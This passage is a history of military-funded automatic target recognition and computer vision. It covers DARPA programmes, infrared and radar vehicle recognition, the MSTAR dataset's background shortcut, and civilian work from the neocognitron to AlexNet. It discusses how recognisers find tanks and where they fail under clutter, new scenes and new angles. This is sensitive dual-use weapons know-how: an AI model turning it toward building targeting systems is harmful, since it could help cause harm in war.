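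By then Strategic Computing had become part of a government programme to build faster computers. *Computer technology*, a review of Roland and Shiman's book in Issues in Science and Technology, says it would be misleading to call the initiative a failure, despite at least eight attempts to impose a management scheme. The initiative left target recognition with trained people, faster machines and general methods, but no system that could reliably find a vehicle in an ordinary landscape.

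DARPA had meanwhile become interested in neural networks again. From October 1987 to February 1988, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory assessed the field for the agency in a study directed by Bernard Widrow, an engineer who had built learning machines around the same time as Frank Rosenblatt. The study recommended a programme of several hundred million dollars over eight years. DARPA started with a much smaller one, which compared neural networks with conventional methods on tasks that included speech, sonar and automatic target recognition.

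In 1989 Dean Pomerleau at Carnegie Mellon trained a neural network on computer-generated pictures of roads, each labelled with the correct steering direction. The network then drove the university's vehicle along a 400-metre path through woods. It learned what the edge of a road looks like from the examples, without any handwritten rule, which made the approach far easier to transfer to a new kind of image than a set of handwritten models.

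### The case against Strategic Computing

The organised opposition came from Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility (CPSR), a group that grew out of discussions among computer scientists in Palo Alto, California, in the early 1980s. Three of its members, Severo Ornstein, Brian Smith and Lucy Suchman, published a critique in February 1985, which the magazine Computers and People (1985) reprinted. Ornstein had helped to build the ARPANET, DARPA's computer network. Suchman also co-wrote the 2024 study of military grant calls, so her criticism of such funding spans four decades.

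They objected to relying on computers for critical decisions in war, not to the underlying technology or to military projects as such. DARPA had argued that battles were becoming too fast for people and too unpredictable for existing computers, which can only follow fixed rules. It proposed computers that could adapt. The three replied that there might be no reliable way to make decisions in such conditions, with computers or with people, and that promising one would give politicians a false sense of security.

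The critics' main evidence was the American system for detecting a nuclear attack. It had raised false alarms because of a moonrise, a flock of geese, a failing chip, and an operator who loaded a training tape by mistake. People with common sense had always had time to step in. The critics argued that common sense depends on a vast background of experience that nobody can write down in advance. Someone who gives a friend directions doesn't have to mention fallen trees or flat tyres. A computer without that background will go wrong when something unexpected happens, and DARPA itself said that war was unpredictable.

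This argument is strong where a mistake could start a nuclear war, and stronger still because attacks are so rare that nearly every alarm will be false. It is weaker against a reconnaissance vehicle or a program that marks tanks for a gunner, because a person can check the result or a mistake would do less harm. It also depends on the limits of computers, so it weakens as they improve. Because the critics accepted the underlying technology, DARPA could have agreed with them completely and kept funding all of the vision research.

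The programme's managers argued in the plan and before Congress that the United States needed better machines to hold off larger armies, that pilots and commanders already had more information than they could handle, and that stronger defences would make a major war less likely. Their best example was a radar that tracked the centre of a group of four aircraft and lost all of them when they split up. The fix was simple but took days to program at home and fly to the front, whereas an adaptable computer might have handled the manoeuvre at once.

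At a Senate hearing in April 1984, Joseph Biden asked Cooper what would happen if the president made a mistake in responding to a Soviet missile launch. Cooper answered, "We might have the technology so he couldn't make a mistake." Biden told Cooper he did not want him running the programme. Opinion among computer scientists was more divided. *Strategic computing at DARPA*, an assessment published in July 1985 in the same journal as the critique, found the initiative overscheduled but "basically sound".

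The criticism does not seem to have stopped any of the projects. DARPA hired the contractors for the Pilot's Associate the year after the critique appeared, and both that project and the vehicle ended after running into technical and budgetary trouble. CPSR had more influence on the public argument over President Reagan's plan for missile defence in space. *Against artificial intelligence in weapons*, Jacky's collection of articles from 1985 to 1987, includes one from *The Atlantic* on why the software for such a system would be a serious problem, and a report for the group's newsletter on a debate about the same question.

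### Who chose the research questions

Historians disagree about who was using whom when the military funded AI research. Writing in Communications of the ACM, Thomas Haigh calls the founders of AI "brilliant boondogglers" who diverted a little Cold War money to their own obsessions. He quotes Philip Agre, who trained at MIT, describing the military as a "wildly indulgent master". Both were thinking mostly of the earlier years, when ARPA funded a few laboratories with few conditions.

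The vision programmes gave researchers less freedom. DARPA chose the problems, which is why professors studied infrared pictures of vehicles and aerial photographs of airfields, and from 1983 it also set deadlines. But it rarely told researchers which methods to use. Brooks was free to ask how a program could reason about shape, and he tested his answer on passenger jets. Ronald Ohlander, who managed the vision research under Strategic Computing, funded a separate vehicle at Carnegie Mellon partly to see what a university could do with much less money than Martin Marietta had.

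Researchers who followed their own curiosity still gave Licklider what he had asked for, since general methods could later be put to military use. General methods also grew out of practical problems. In *From Image Analysis to Computer Vision*, Rosenfeld (1998) traces the field's methods to character recognition, medical microscopy and particle physics as well as aerial photographs, and finds that all of these required much the same steps. He attributes most of the practical progress to faster computers. The basic methods would probably have developed without DARPA, though perhaps more slowly and with fewer military examples.

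Basic research and military work are hard to separate in Rosenfeld's career. He had worked on target cueing with Westinghouse, and he was the first to suggest that DARPA build an autonomous land vehicle. Martin Marietta then hired many of Maryland's graduates to work on the vehicle.

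## Recognising vehicles in infrared and radar images

The University of Maryland's methods for finding vehicles in thermal images stayed in use after the project that paid for them ended. In the 1980s engineers at defence companies compared, adapted and extended them, and ATR became an engineering field with its own sensors, image collections and test sites. *Automatic Target Recognition*, by Bir Bhanu, surveyed the field in July 1986. Bhanu had done the work at Ford Aerospace, the car maker's defence subsidiary, and published it from the University of Utah. Its examples were cruise missiles, a remotely piloted aircraft called Aquila, and a night-flying and targeting aid for fighter pilots. Bhanu wanted the software to take people out of the process altogether because he considered a system with a person in it slow, unreliable and vulnerable.

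### Why infrared recognisers failed outside the laboratory

In the easiest case, a truck with a warm engine appears in a thermal image as a bright patch on darker ground. A program could find the patch by comparing it with its surroundings, much as the Cornell group had done in 1962. The program then had to outline the patch accurately, because all its later measurements depended on the shape.

One Maryland method, called superslice, assumed that a correct outline runs along an edge, where the brightness changes sharply. Suppose that the ground varies in brightness between 90 and 110 and a truck is at about 150. With a threshold of 105, the program keeps every point brighter than that, which includes the truck and scraps of warm ground, and the outline passes through places where the brightness hardly changes. With a threshold of 130, the outline follows the sharp step between truck and ground.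 Superslice tried several thresholds and, for each object, chose the one whose outline best matched the edges, so two vehicles in the same picture could have different thresholds. It had trouble when a vehicle was partly hotter and partly colder than the ground, because no single threshold catches both parts. Bhanu described such vehicles as common.

Designers reported good classification scores for such programs on small sets of images. In practice, according to Bhanu, the programs were only partly successful and raised too many false alarms. The same tank looked different from one day to the next, other objects had the same shape as the targets, smoke or trees hid part of the vehicle, and the programs used little of the other information in the scene.

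Bhanu estimated that a designer needed between 10 and 200 sample images for every combination of vehicle, viewing angle and setting. Five vehicles seen from 12 directions in 10 settings make 600 combinations, which would require between 6,000 and 120,000 images. Maryland researchers had 51 images when they compared methods of outlining targets at a DARPA workshop in 1982.

Bhanu hoped that expert systems would make up for some of this by using knowledge about the scene. In one of the survey's examples, a program marked many possible vehicles, and the three real ones were those beside a road. Looking near roads helps only when enemy vehicles stay close to them. Bhanu admitted that most of this work had no results yet.

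### The Army's model landscape

The Army tested these programs at its night-vision laboratory at Fort Belvoir, Virginia. Ratches and colleagues counted more than 75 designs that the Army had evaluated since the early 1980s. Many of the tests used a model landscape at a scale of 1 to 400. Technicians painted the vehicles, rocks and trees by hand so that a television camera, with black and white reversed, would produce pictures resembling thermal images. The Army found no statistical difference between a program's results on these pictures and on matching real thermal images. The model let the Army test programs built years apart on the same scene.

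The 1984 and 1986 tests used pictures without clutter (everything in a scene that the observer is not looking for) because the programs raised so many false alarms when it was present. Even without clutter, the programs did little better than guessing at telling tanks, personnel carriers and trucks apart. From 1988 the Army tested programs that compared each patch of an image with stored templates. These found about 80% of the targets in low to medium clutter and were much better at telling the vehicle types apart, but they still raised many false alarms.

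The programs were still far from matching human vision. With eight vehicle types to choose from, people who had detected an M60 tank named it correctly 77% of the time. The programs were right 17% of the time, when guessing would have given 12.5%, and they mistook the tank for an M163, a tracked anti-aircraft gun, slightly more often than they named it correctly. People and programs tended to confuse different pairs of vehicles, so they may have been using different features of the images.

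Better sensors did not always improve detection. The Army had specified its new infrared detectors partly to suit the software, with square pixels and steadier images. But in heavy clutter, one template program detected fewer targets when images were very coarse or very sharp than at resolutions in between. The extra detail in sharp images apparently made it harder to tell where the vehicle ended and the bushes began. Heavy clutter cut the best achievable detection rate by up to 40%.

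Ratches and colleagues thought the main obstacle was that nobody could measure clutter. In infrared images of the American desert, clutter is heavy for a program that detects people, because cacti look like people, but there is hardly any for a program that detects vehicles. A measure of clutter therefore has to depend on the target. Without one, engineers could not predict how well a program would work in a new place, so they had to build it and test it there. By trial and error, they found that combining thermal images with radar or laser measurements cut false alarms almost tenfold in a desert test. Distance helps because a program can use it to calculate an object's size and reject anything too large or too small to be a tank.

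The Army's engineers also wanted a standard set of images, open to all researchers. By then, ATR had entered the mainstream academic literature. A leading computer vision journal published the engineers' review in September 1997, and another journal had devoted its January issue to the subject. *Introduction to the Special Issue on Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (1997) presented ATR as an extremely important capability for weapons and surveillance, and as a way to reduce people's workload.

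### Mines and rocks

A small public dataset already existed for sonar. In 1988 Paul Gorman, of an aerospace company, and Terrence Sejnowski, who studied the brain and neural networks at Johns Hopkins University, trained a network to tell the echo of a metal cylinder from that of a rock of roughly the same shape. Navies have the same problem when they look for mines on the seabed. The data are now a free benchmark in the UCI Machine Learning Repository, *Connectionist Bench (Sonar, Mines vs. Rocks)*, with the cylinder labelled "M", for mine.

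The set holds 208 echoes, 111 from the cylinder and 97 from rock, taken at angles spanning 90 degrees for the cylinder and 180 for the rock. Each echo is a list of 60 numbers between 0 and 1 that record the energy in successive frequency bands. Gorman and Sejnowski gave these numbers to a network with one layer of hidden units, which sit between the input and the output, and trained it by the method that Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams had published two years earlier. With 12 hidden units, the network classified about 85% of new echoes correctly when the researchers split the data at random into training and test sets, and about 90% when they made sure the training set covered every angle in the test set. Always answering "mine" would have been right 53% of the time.

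Gorman and Sejnowski then examined the hidden units to find out which properties of the echo the network had learned to use. Frank Rosenblatt had been interested in this kind of question about learning, and a mine-hunter would have asked it too. It had taken a few years for the perceptron to be applied to a naval problem, but Gorman and Sejnowski studied learning and tested the network on sonar echoes in the same experiment. The network was still far from a working mine detector, because it had been trained on one cylinder and a few hundred echoes, which did not cover the variety of a real seabed.

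The file is smaller than 100 kilobytes, and anyone may use it for any purpose. Students still practise on it, and most of them probably see it as just a convenient table of numbers with two labels.

### MSTAR

In the mid-1990s DARPA and the Air Force began a similar but much larger programme using synthetic-aperture radar (SAR). It was called MSTAR, for Moving and Stationary Target Acquisition and Recognition.

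An antenna small enough to fit on an aircraft gives a blurred image from several kilometres away. SAR gets round this by recording echoes along a stretch of the flight and combining them as if one very long antenna had received them. To separate two points a distance *δ* apart, at range *R* and wavelength *λ*, the aircraft has to record over a path of about

*L* = *λR* / 2*δ*.

A radar with a wavelength of 3 centimetres must fly about 250 metres to separate points 30 centimetres apart at a range of 5 kilometres. In the resulting image, metal corners that face the radar appear as bright points, the rest of the vehicle is dim, and a dark shadow covers the area behind the vehicle that the radar could not reach. If the vehicle turns by a few degrees, the bright points move.

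Sandia National Laboratories, a nuclear weapons laboratory with its own airborne radar, collected the images in 1995 and 1996 by flying past vehicles parked on flat grassland to capture them from all sides. The Air Force released part of the collection to the public. The standard test uses ten vehicles: eight Soviet-designed armoured vehicles or guns, a Soviet truck and an American bulldozer. A program is trained on images taken with the radar looking down at 17 degrees, and is then tested on images taken at 15 degrees. A recent version has 3,671 training images and 3,203 test images, each with one vehicle in the middle.

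DARPA wanted more than a program that learned from examples. Keydel, Lee and Moore (1996) explained in *MSTAR extended operating conditions* that a system comparing new images with stored ones is limited to the situations the stored images show. The programme's engineers planned to use a model of the vehicle to predict how it would look in any situation, as the ACRONYM system had done for airliners, and to test the predictions under conditions that no stored image covered. Ross and Mossing (1999) reported that the staff had learned a good deal from running MSTAR about how independent a test must be of the training data.

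Most outside users trained programs on the public images, the approach DARPA had hoped to improve on. It worked very well on the standard test. By 2001 a statistical method from Washington University in St. Louis had reached about 97% accuracy. In 2016 researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai reported 99% with a convolutional network, which applies the same small feature detectors across the whole image. Many other networks have since matched that result.

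These scores measure less than an armed force would need to know. Every test image contains one of the ten vehicles, already found and centred, so the test doesn't measure false alarms, which had been the Army's main complaint for years. The radar's angle also changes by only two degrees between training and test.

### How much of the score came from the grass

A worse flaw in the test was that each vehicle's training and test images showed the same surroundings. Grassland looks uniform to a person, but its radar echo depends on the height, density and dampness of the plants, so a program could tell the vehicles apart partly by the ground they stood on. Two German radar researchers, Rolf Schumacher and Joachim Schiller, warned in 2005 that several methods owed their high scores to this. The story of the network that learned the weather is probably a legend, but the field's most widely used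 test contained the same mistake.

Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR*, used the Shapley value to measure how much the vehicle, its shadow and the background each contributed to a network's score for the right answer. The Shapley value comes from cooperative game theory, where it divides a joint result fairly among the players, which here are the three image regions. Each region's value is the average change in the score when that region is added to the image, taken over every order in which the regions could be added.

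Suppose an image has only two regions, and the network gives a score of 6 for the vehicle alone, 4 for the background alone, and 9 for both. The vehicle adds 6 if it comes first and 5 if it comes second, so its value is the average, 5.5. The background adds 4 or 3, so its value is 3.5. The two values add up to 9, and the background's share is 39%.

Across eight networks, the background accounted for between 27% and 50% of the result. Its share was largest in the network with the most parameters, which scored 98% on the test although the vehicle accounted for only 27% of the result. Li and colleagues suspected that the networks were using the difference in brightness between vehicle and background, which varied from class to class in the same way in both sets of images. When they evened out this difference, the background's share fell, but the larger networks still used the background, presumably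 through its texture.

Such calculations depend on what replaces the missing region, and a network can fail on an altered image just because it was not trained on similar ones. In one study, a network trained on whole images fell from 98% to 33% accuracy when the background was blanked out. This could mean that the network relied on the background, or only that it had not been trained on images without one. Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, avoided this problem by training and testing networks on images with the same part missing. A network given only a 16-pixel-wide strip of ground around the edge of each image still identified the vehicle correctly 73.3% of the time.

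| Test | Whole image | Ground only | Vehicle and ground close to it | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSTAR, ten vehicles | 99.1% | 73.3% | 98.5% | 10% |
| ATRNet-STAR, same scenes as in training | 90.8% | 63.3% | 87.3% | 2.5% |
| ATRNet-STAR, new scenes | 22.8% | 6.9% | 30.8% | 2.5% |

The MSTAR row means that we cannot tell from a score of 99% whether a network has used the vehicle or the background. It does not mean that the networks ignore the vehicle, because the vehicle with a little ground around it is nearly enough for recognition.

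### New scenes and new angles

The other two rows use ATRNet-STAR, a newer dataset. Researchers at China's National University of Defense Technology, where Li and colleagues also work, published it in 2025, partly because MSTAR's images were all taken in a single grass field. It has about 97,000 images of 40 civilian models, from cars to buses and trucks, in five kinds of scene. In one of its official tests, a program is trained on images from sandstone and bare soil, then tested on images from a city, a factory area and woodland. In the 2025 results for that test, networks working from ordinary radar images scored between 13% and 34%.

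Shaya's network scored 97% on unused images of the training scenes but only 22.8% on the new scenes. When it was never given the distant background, it recovered only 8 of the 74 lost points, but the gain implies that the background had been misleading it. This is better evidence than the MSTAR result for the claim that networks use the background even when the vehicle is in full view. Part of the remaining loss may come from the ground near the vehicle, because the square that Shaya kept was 80 pixels wide and the typical vehicle's box only 45, so about two-thirds of the square lay outside the box. The test is also harsh, because 29 of the 40 vehicle models appear in only one training scene.

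The angle of view matters about as much. Shaya used images from four angles between 15 and 60 degrees, training networks on some of the angles and testing them on the rest. Accuracy averaged 57% when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees away, 39% when it was 30 degrees away and 26% when it was 45 degrees away. Adding a second or third training angle did not help, but Shaya kept the total number of images fixed, so each added angle left fewer images from the angle closest to the test. An air force that could collect more images at each new angle would probably benefit from doing so.

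More troublingly, gaps in the training images did more harm when they affected only a few vehicles. Shaya gave the network images at the test angle for most vehicles, but the nearest images of a few were 45 degrees away. The network named those few correctly 9% of the time, compared with 22% when it lacked images at that angle for every vehicle. It usually mistook them for well-covered vehicles. Armed forces are likely to have such gaps in their collections, because they have much better access to their own and allied vehicles than to an enemy's.

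A larger model trained on radar images did not solve these problems. SARATR-X, also from the Chinese university, had learned by filling in hidden parts of about 180,000 unlabelled radar images. It too failed in new scenes, and with the vehicle blanked out it scored 4 to 6 points higher than Shaya's other network, which had started from ordinary photographs. Filling in hidden parts may have taught it a great deal about how terrain looks, but Shaya did not test this explanation.

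The methods of 2026 are much better than those of 1986. On these public tests, they reach near-perfect scores when conditions stay the same, but they still lose most of their accuracy when the scene or viewing angle changes. Armed forces may do better with secret image collections that cover more conditions.

### Who used the free data

Some academics worked on target recognition under contract in these years. *A Unified Multiresolution Framework for Automatic Target Recognition (ATR)* (Fisher, Grimson and Willsky, 2001) reported on a project at MIT's Artificial Intelligence Laboratory that the Air Force oversaw from August 1997 to December 2000. The MSTAR images also brought in people without such contracts. The Air Force kept an alphabetical bibliography of papers that used the images, and the March 2004 version reached its 27th entry at the letter C (AFRL, 2004).

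Many later users of the data had no connection to American defence money. *Automatic Target Recognition in Synthetic Aperture Radar Imagery* (El-Darymli, Gill and colleagues, 2016), a long review of the field, acknowledges support from a Newfoundland development agency, a regional innovation fund and Canada's civilian science council. Li and colleagues, at a university that trains officers for the Chinese armed forces, had support from a national research programme, China's natural science foundation and Hunan province. DARPA had paid once for the flights and the labelling, and researchers in several countries then worked on its problem with their own governments' money.

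The Air Force evidently thought this worth repeating. *Wide Angle SAR Data for Target Discrimination Research*, by Dungan, Ash and colleagues, describes a "challenge problem" that the laboratory released to the public on DVD, covering 56 targets, including 33 civilian vehicles. A later release pairs measured radar images with computer simulations of the same vehicles, so that programs might learn from simulations where real images are missing. *The Synthetic and Measured Paired and Labeled Experiment (SAMPLE) Dataset* says wider access should speed up research, though the military cleared only some of the images for public release.

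Researchers can use MSTAR without joining a weapons programme, because the dataset is free to download. It has the labels and known best score that a graduate student needs, so for many it was the obvious choice for publishing on radar images. University rules against secret research do not apply, because the data are public and the results are published. A researcher who refuses to use MSTAR does not prevent others from using it.

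It is harder to judge what the Air Force got in return. Some of the work in twenty years of papers on the ten-vehicle test went into raising a score that the grass had inflated. But outsiders also found the flaw, which they could do only because the images were public. By releasing the images, the United States also gave up control over who learned from them. By 2026 images were being shared in both directions, and Shaya, who works in Arizona, ran most of the new experiments on images that a Chinese military university had given away.

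## The same research on civilian money: Japan, Bell Labs and Canada

Researchers at Fudan University tried a convolutional network on the MSTAR radar images in 2016. Engineers at a Japanese public broadcaster, an American telephone company and a Canadian university had developed the method outside target recognition programmes over more than thirty years, mostly to model the brain or to read handwriting. Armed forces paid for little of that work directly, so it is the closest this history has to a comparison case. The comparison is imperfect because the engineers took their main idea from animal experiments that the American armed forces had helped to fund.

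### Frogs, cats and the Air Force

A frog will starve surrounded by food that does not move, but it will leap at anything that is the size of an insect and moves like one. In *What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain*, Lettvin, Maturana and colleagues (1959) studied how much of this selection happens in the eye. At MIT, they placed a frog facing the inner surface of an aluminium hemisphere, moved small objects across that surface with a magnet, and recorded the signals in single fibres of the optic nerve.

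They found four kinds of fibre, which showed that the eye was already picking out useful patterns before anything reached the brain. One kind responded to a sharp edge that entered its part of the view and stayed there, another to a small dark object with a curved outline, another to a moving edge, and the last to a general dimming. The curved-outline fibres, which the team was tempted to call "bug perceivers", kept responding when the lighting changed, but did not respond to a moving background of grass and flowers with no small object in front of it.

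The Army Signal Corps, the Air Force, the Navy and Bell Telephone Laboratories funded the work. The team also thanked Oliver Selfridge, whose pattern-recognising machines had helped prompt the experiments, so engineering influenced the biology too.

Less than three years later, an engineer at Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory, which worked mainly for the Navy, used the findings about the frog's eye to design a way of detecting aircraft on radar. On a radar screen, an aircraft is a moving spot among random spots that look just like it. In *The Frog and the Radar Display*, Cote (1962) proposed copying the screen onto two sheets of light-sensitive elements. Elements on the second sheet faded slowly, so a moving spot left a trail. A third sheet added the light at each point on the first to the light from a circle of points on the second. An aircraft would light up points in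 the circle one after another and produce a high total, but random spots rarely would. Cote tested part of the design with two television cameras, on a screen so cluttered that people could not tell which spot was the aircraft. After several seconds, the false alarms faded and the aircraft remained.

*Functional Electronic Model of the Frog Retina* (Herscher and Kelley, 1963) described a machine that the electronics company RCA had built to reproduce all four of the frog retina's operations. According to *Time* magazine's *Electronics: Man-Made Frog's Eye* (1963), the Air Force hoped a practical version could watch a radar screen and report only aircraft or missiles that might be hostile.

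The cat experiments mattered more in the long run. David Hubel joined the US Army because of the doctor draft and began studying vision at the Walter Reed Army Institute of Research. According to Harvard Medical School, the "benign neglect" of the scientists he worked under there helped him invent the tungsten electrode. For *Receptive Fields of Single Neurones in the Cat's Striate Cortex*, Hubel and Torsten Wiesel (1959) used the electrode to record from single cells in the visual cortex of 24 anaesthetised cats while shining spots and slits of light into the animals' eyes.

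Flooding the eye with light had little effect on most cells, and tests with small spots of light showed why. In one typical cell, light on a narrow vertical strip made the cell fire more, and light on either side made it fire less. The cell in effect detected vertical lines at one place. A vertical slit of light that covered only the strip gave a strong response, but a horizontal slit gave none because it covered a little of the strip and more of the sides.

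Hubel and Wiesel (1962) called such cells simple and described others they called complex. A complex cell also needed a line at the right angle, but the line could be anywhere in the cell's part of the view. They suggested that each complex cell receives signals from several simple cells that respond to the same angle at slightly different places. This would explain how an animal can recognise a shape that has moved.

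The US Public Health Service and the Air Force Office of Scientific Research together funded both papers. Nothing in the experiments suggests that the Air Force influenced them, and the health service might well have funded them alone. But if civilian research must involve no military money, the research that follows doesn't qualify, because the Air Force partly funded its first step.

### Fukushima's neocognitron

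Kunihiko Fukushima worked in the laboratories of NHK, Japan's public broadcaster, where researchers studied sight and hearing as well as transmitters. In *Neocognitron* (Fukushima, 1980), he set out to build a model that could recognise patterns as people do, hoping it would help explain the brain. He named Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron among the earlier attempts. Both the perceptron and his own previous model responded to a pattern in a new position as if it were a new one. He acknowledged no outside funder.

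The neocognitron alternates two kinds of layer, modelled on the simple and complex cells. An S-layer detects features. Its cells are arranged in planes, and each cell takes input from a patch of 5 by 5 points. All the cells in a plane have the same connection strengths, so they detect the same feature, such as the peak at the top of an A, in different places. The first S-layer has 24 planes of 16 by 16 cells, or 6,144 cells with 25 connections each. If the cells learned independently, they would need 153,600 separate connection strengths. Sharing strengths within each plane reduces that to 600.

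A C-layer then makes the result less dependent on position, a step engineers now call pooling. Each C-cell takes input from a small group of neighbouring S-cells in one plane and responds if at least one of them responds strongly. If the A moves slightly, a neighbouring S-cell detects the peak instead, and the C-cell still responds.

The next S-layer detects arrangements of these features. One of its cells might respond to a peak above two junctions where the crossbar meets the legs, and another C-layer then tolerates small shifts in the position of that arrangement. After three such stages, each of the 24 cells in the last layer receives input from the whole image. The tolerance has to build up gradually, because a network that discarded all information about position in a single step could not distinguish an A from the same strokes scattered across the page.

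Fukushima simulated the network on a computer and showed it the digits 0 to 4, 20 times each, in random positions, without giving it the right answers. Each pattern strengthened the connections of the S-cells that responded most strongly, and every other cell in the same plane got the same change. By the end, each digit activated its own cell in the last layer, wherever the digit appeared and despite small changes in its size or shape. The network could also learn all ten digits, but only with careful adjustment, and Fukushima's computer did not have enough memory for a larger network.

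Fukushima, a broadcaster's employee working on a theory of the brain, made progress on a problem the CIA had spent years on. His network reduced the need to standardise each image first, which had held up the CIA's photo-screening machines in the 1960s. Some standardising was still needed, because the network could not handle large rotations and an aircraft photographed from above may point in any direction.

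### The Japanese declarations against military research

Fukushima worked in Japan, whose scientists had formally renounced research for war. The Science Council of Japan, which represents the country's researchers, resolved in 1950, a year after its founding, that scientists would never take part in research for the purpose of war. In 1967 it issued a second statement rejecting research for "military purposes", a wider category, after it emerged that the US Army had helped to pay for an international semiconductor conference in Kyoto the year before.

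The statements had moral authority, and many universities followed them, but they had no legal force. There is no sign that they influenced Fukushima's choice of subject, and his employer, a broadcaster, had little reason to work on weapons. They also could not have controlled how others used his results, because he published them in English in an international journal and a promise not to do military research does not prevent others from using published work.

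The declarations came under pressure in 2015, when Japan's defence ministry began to offer grants for basic research at universities and companies. The budget grew from 300 million yen in the first year to 11 billion (about $100 million) in 2017. In March 2017 the Council reaffirmed its two earlier statements and criticised the scheme because ministry officials would oversee the progress of the research. It asked universities to review each proposal on technical and ethical grounds, but did not tell scientists to refuse the money. The Council had a practical reason for stopping short of a ban. It could no longer define military research by its content, because a health ministry and a defence ministry may fund the same work.

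Applications from universities fell from 58 in 2015 to about a dozen in 2018. The Council's stance probably discouraged some researchers, though the first drop came before the 2017 statement. Applications have risen again in the 2020s. In 2022 the Council's president told the government that it was no longer practical to divide research simply into dual-use and other kinds. A law passed in 2025 provided for the Council to change from a government body to a separate corporation in October 2026. Many of its members opposed the change as a threat to its independence.

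This is the longest-running attempt by any country's scientists to stay out of military research. It seems to have kept much of Japan's university science away from the country's defence ministry for decades, but it could not stop foreign armed forces from using published Japanese research.

### Reading postcodes and cheques

Yann LeCun, a French computer scientist, joined AT&T's Bell Laboratories in 1988 after working with Geoffrey Hinton. The US Postal Service wanted machines that could read handwritten zip codes. According to Guinness World Records' *First neural network to identify handwritten characters*, the Postal Service donated 9,298 scanned digits in 1989, from mail that had passed through Buffalo, New York.

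LeCun's networks used the same alternation of feature detectors and pooling as the neocognitron, but they learned from labelled examples by the 1986 method of Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, which passes corrections back through all the layers. Layers of this type are called convolutional, after the mathematical operation they perform. A small grid of weights, called a filter, slides across the image. At each position, the network multiplies each weight *w* by the brightness *x* of the point beneath it and adds up the results:

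*y*(*i*, *j*) = Σ *w*(*a*, *b*) × *x*(*i* + *a*, *j* + *b*),

where *i* and *j* are the filter's position in the image, and the sum runs over all the rows *a* and columns *b* of the filter.

A filter with three identical rows of −1, 2, −1 works roughly like the cat's simple cell, because light in the middle column raises its output and light on either side lowers it. The filter slides across an image three points high and seven wide, in which lit points are 1 and dark points are 0, and fits in five positions.

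| Image | Total at each position, left to right | Largest total |
|---|---|---|
| Vertical line in column 3 | −3, 6, −3, 0, 0 | 6 |
| Vertical line in column 5 | 0, 0, −3, 6, −3 | 6 |
| Horizontal line in the middle row | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| Every point lit | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 |

When the line is in column 3, the filter's second position puts its middle column over the line, and the total is 3 × 2 = 6. One step to either side, the line falls under a column of −1s and the total is −3. If the line moves two columns to the right, the 6 does too. A pooling unit that keeps only the largest total gives the same answer for both positions of the line, and it still distinguishes a vertical line from a horizontal one. LeCun's early networks used averages, but the principle is the same. The filter needs nine weights however wide the image is, while separate weights for each position would come to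 45 even in this small example.

In a real network, the weights start at random and the corrections shape them into whatever features help to tell the classes apart, so nobody chooses the −1s and 2s.

LeCun, Boser and colleagues (1989), in *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Back-Propagation Network*, reported an error rate of 1% on the postal digits when the network rejected the least clear 9% or so. That was a good result, but an American postcode has five digits. If each digit had the same independent 9% chance of rejection, the network would read only 0.91⁵, or 62%, of postcodes without help. One person's handwriting tends to be uniformly clear or unclear, so the real share was probably higher. Rejecting doubtful cases is a form of aided recognition, and it suits the post office because a clerk can read the rejected digits and a mistake only delays a letter.

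The network also relied on earlier work by Postal Service contractors, who had found the postcode on each envelope and separated most of the digits. LeCun and colleagues noted that some of these steps are very hard in themselves. The Cornell group had found similar steps hard with aerial photographs in 1962.

In 1996 NCR, a maker of bank machines then owned by the telephone company AT&T, began to sell cheque readers based on LeCun's networks. LeCun estimated that within a few years they were reading 10% to 20% of all cheques in the United States. AT&T and its banking customers had paid to turn the method into a working product, which ATR programmes had not managed to do with their own recognisers.

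But the learning method had a military sponsor. In their 1986 paper, Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams thanked a private foundation and the Office of Naval Research, which had also paid for the perceptron.

### Toronto, ImageNet and the breakthrough of 2012

Hinton left Carnegie Mellon University for the University of Toronto in 1987. He later said that he was reluctant to take Pentagon money, which then paid for most AI research in the United States. He also opposes the use of AI on the battlefield. He is one of the few leading scientists in the history of recognition research who moved to another country partly to avoid military funding.

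Canada could offer Hinton a position through the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), a non-profit that uses government and private money to fund long-term collaborations between researchers. In 2004 CIFAR started a programme on neural computation and perception, with Hinton as its director and LeCun and Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal among its members. Neural networks were out of fashion, and many reviewers thought they were a dead end. The programme was cheap, as it mostly paid for meetings and students, and it kept a small group working on the subject until computers were fast enough and datasets large enough for neural networks to work well.

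The data came from the United States. The National Science Foundation (NSF) estimates in *Decoding the Visual World* that it has put more than $1 billion into research on image recognition and related fields since the late 1960s. That averages under $20 million a year. DARPA's Strategic Computing Initiative spent about the same total in a decade, though on much more than vision. The uses that NSF lists are all civilian, and include medical scans, tractors that recognise weeds, and an app that identifies birds.

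One of its grants supported Fei-Fei Li, whose team released ImageNet in 2009, a public collection of more than 3 million labelled photographs in about 5,000 categories. NSF and technology companies, including Google and Microsoft, paid for the work. The categories came from WordNet, a dictionary that Princeton psychologists had organised by meaning. The Office of Naval Research was one of WordNet's first sponsors.

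From 2010 Li's group ran an annual contest with 1.2 million training images in 1,000 categories. A program could offer five labels for each test image, and it made an error if none was right. In 2012 Hinton's students Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever entered a convolutional network, later known as AlexNet, which they had trained for about a week on two graphics chips made for video games. Its error rate was 15.3%, against 26.2% for the next best entry. This was a cut of about two-fifths, not the half given in NSF's account, and it was large enough that most computer vision researchers switched to neural networks within two or three years.

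AlexNet was a larger version of the network LeCun had built at Bell Labs, with a few improvements. After training, many of the filters in its first layer detected edges at various angles, like the cells Hubel and Wiesel had found in cats.

ImageNet offered anyone more than a thousand examples of most of the thousand categories in its contest, far more than the CIA's contractor had asked for in 1966. The photographs showed dogs, mushrooms and furniture, but also tanks, warships and missiles.

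### DARPA's Deep Learning programme

Lawrence Jackel, who had worked with LeCun at Bell Labs and co-written the 1989 paper, became a programme manager at DARPA in 2003. He started a programme on robots that learn to find their way across rough ground. LeCun, by then at New York University, used convolutional networks in it to judge from camera images which ground was safe to drive on.

In 2009 DARPA began Deep Learning, a programme far smaller than Strategic Computing. Its goal was a single method that could learn its own features from pictures, sound or text, preferably without labels. Stanford and New York University were among the contractors, and researchers there published their results openly.

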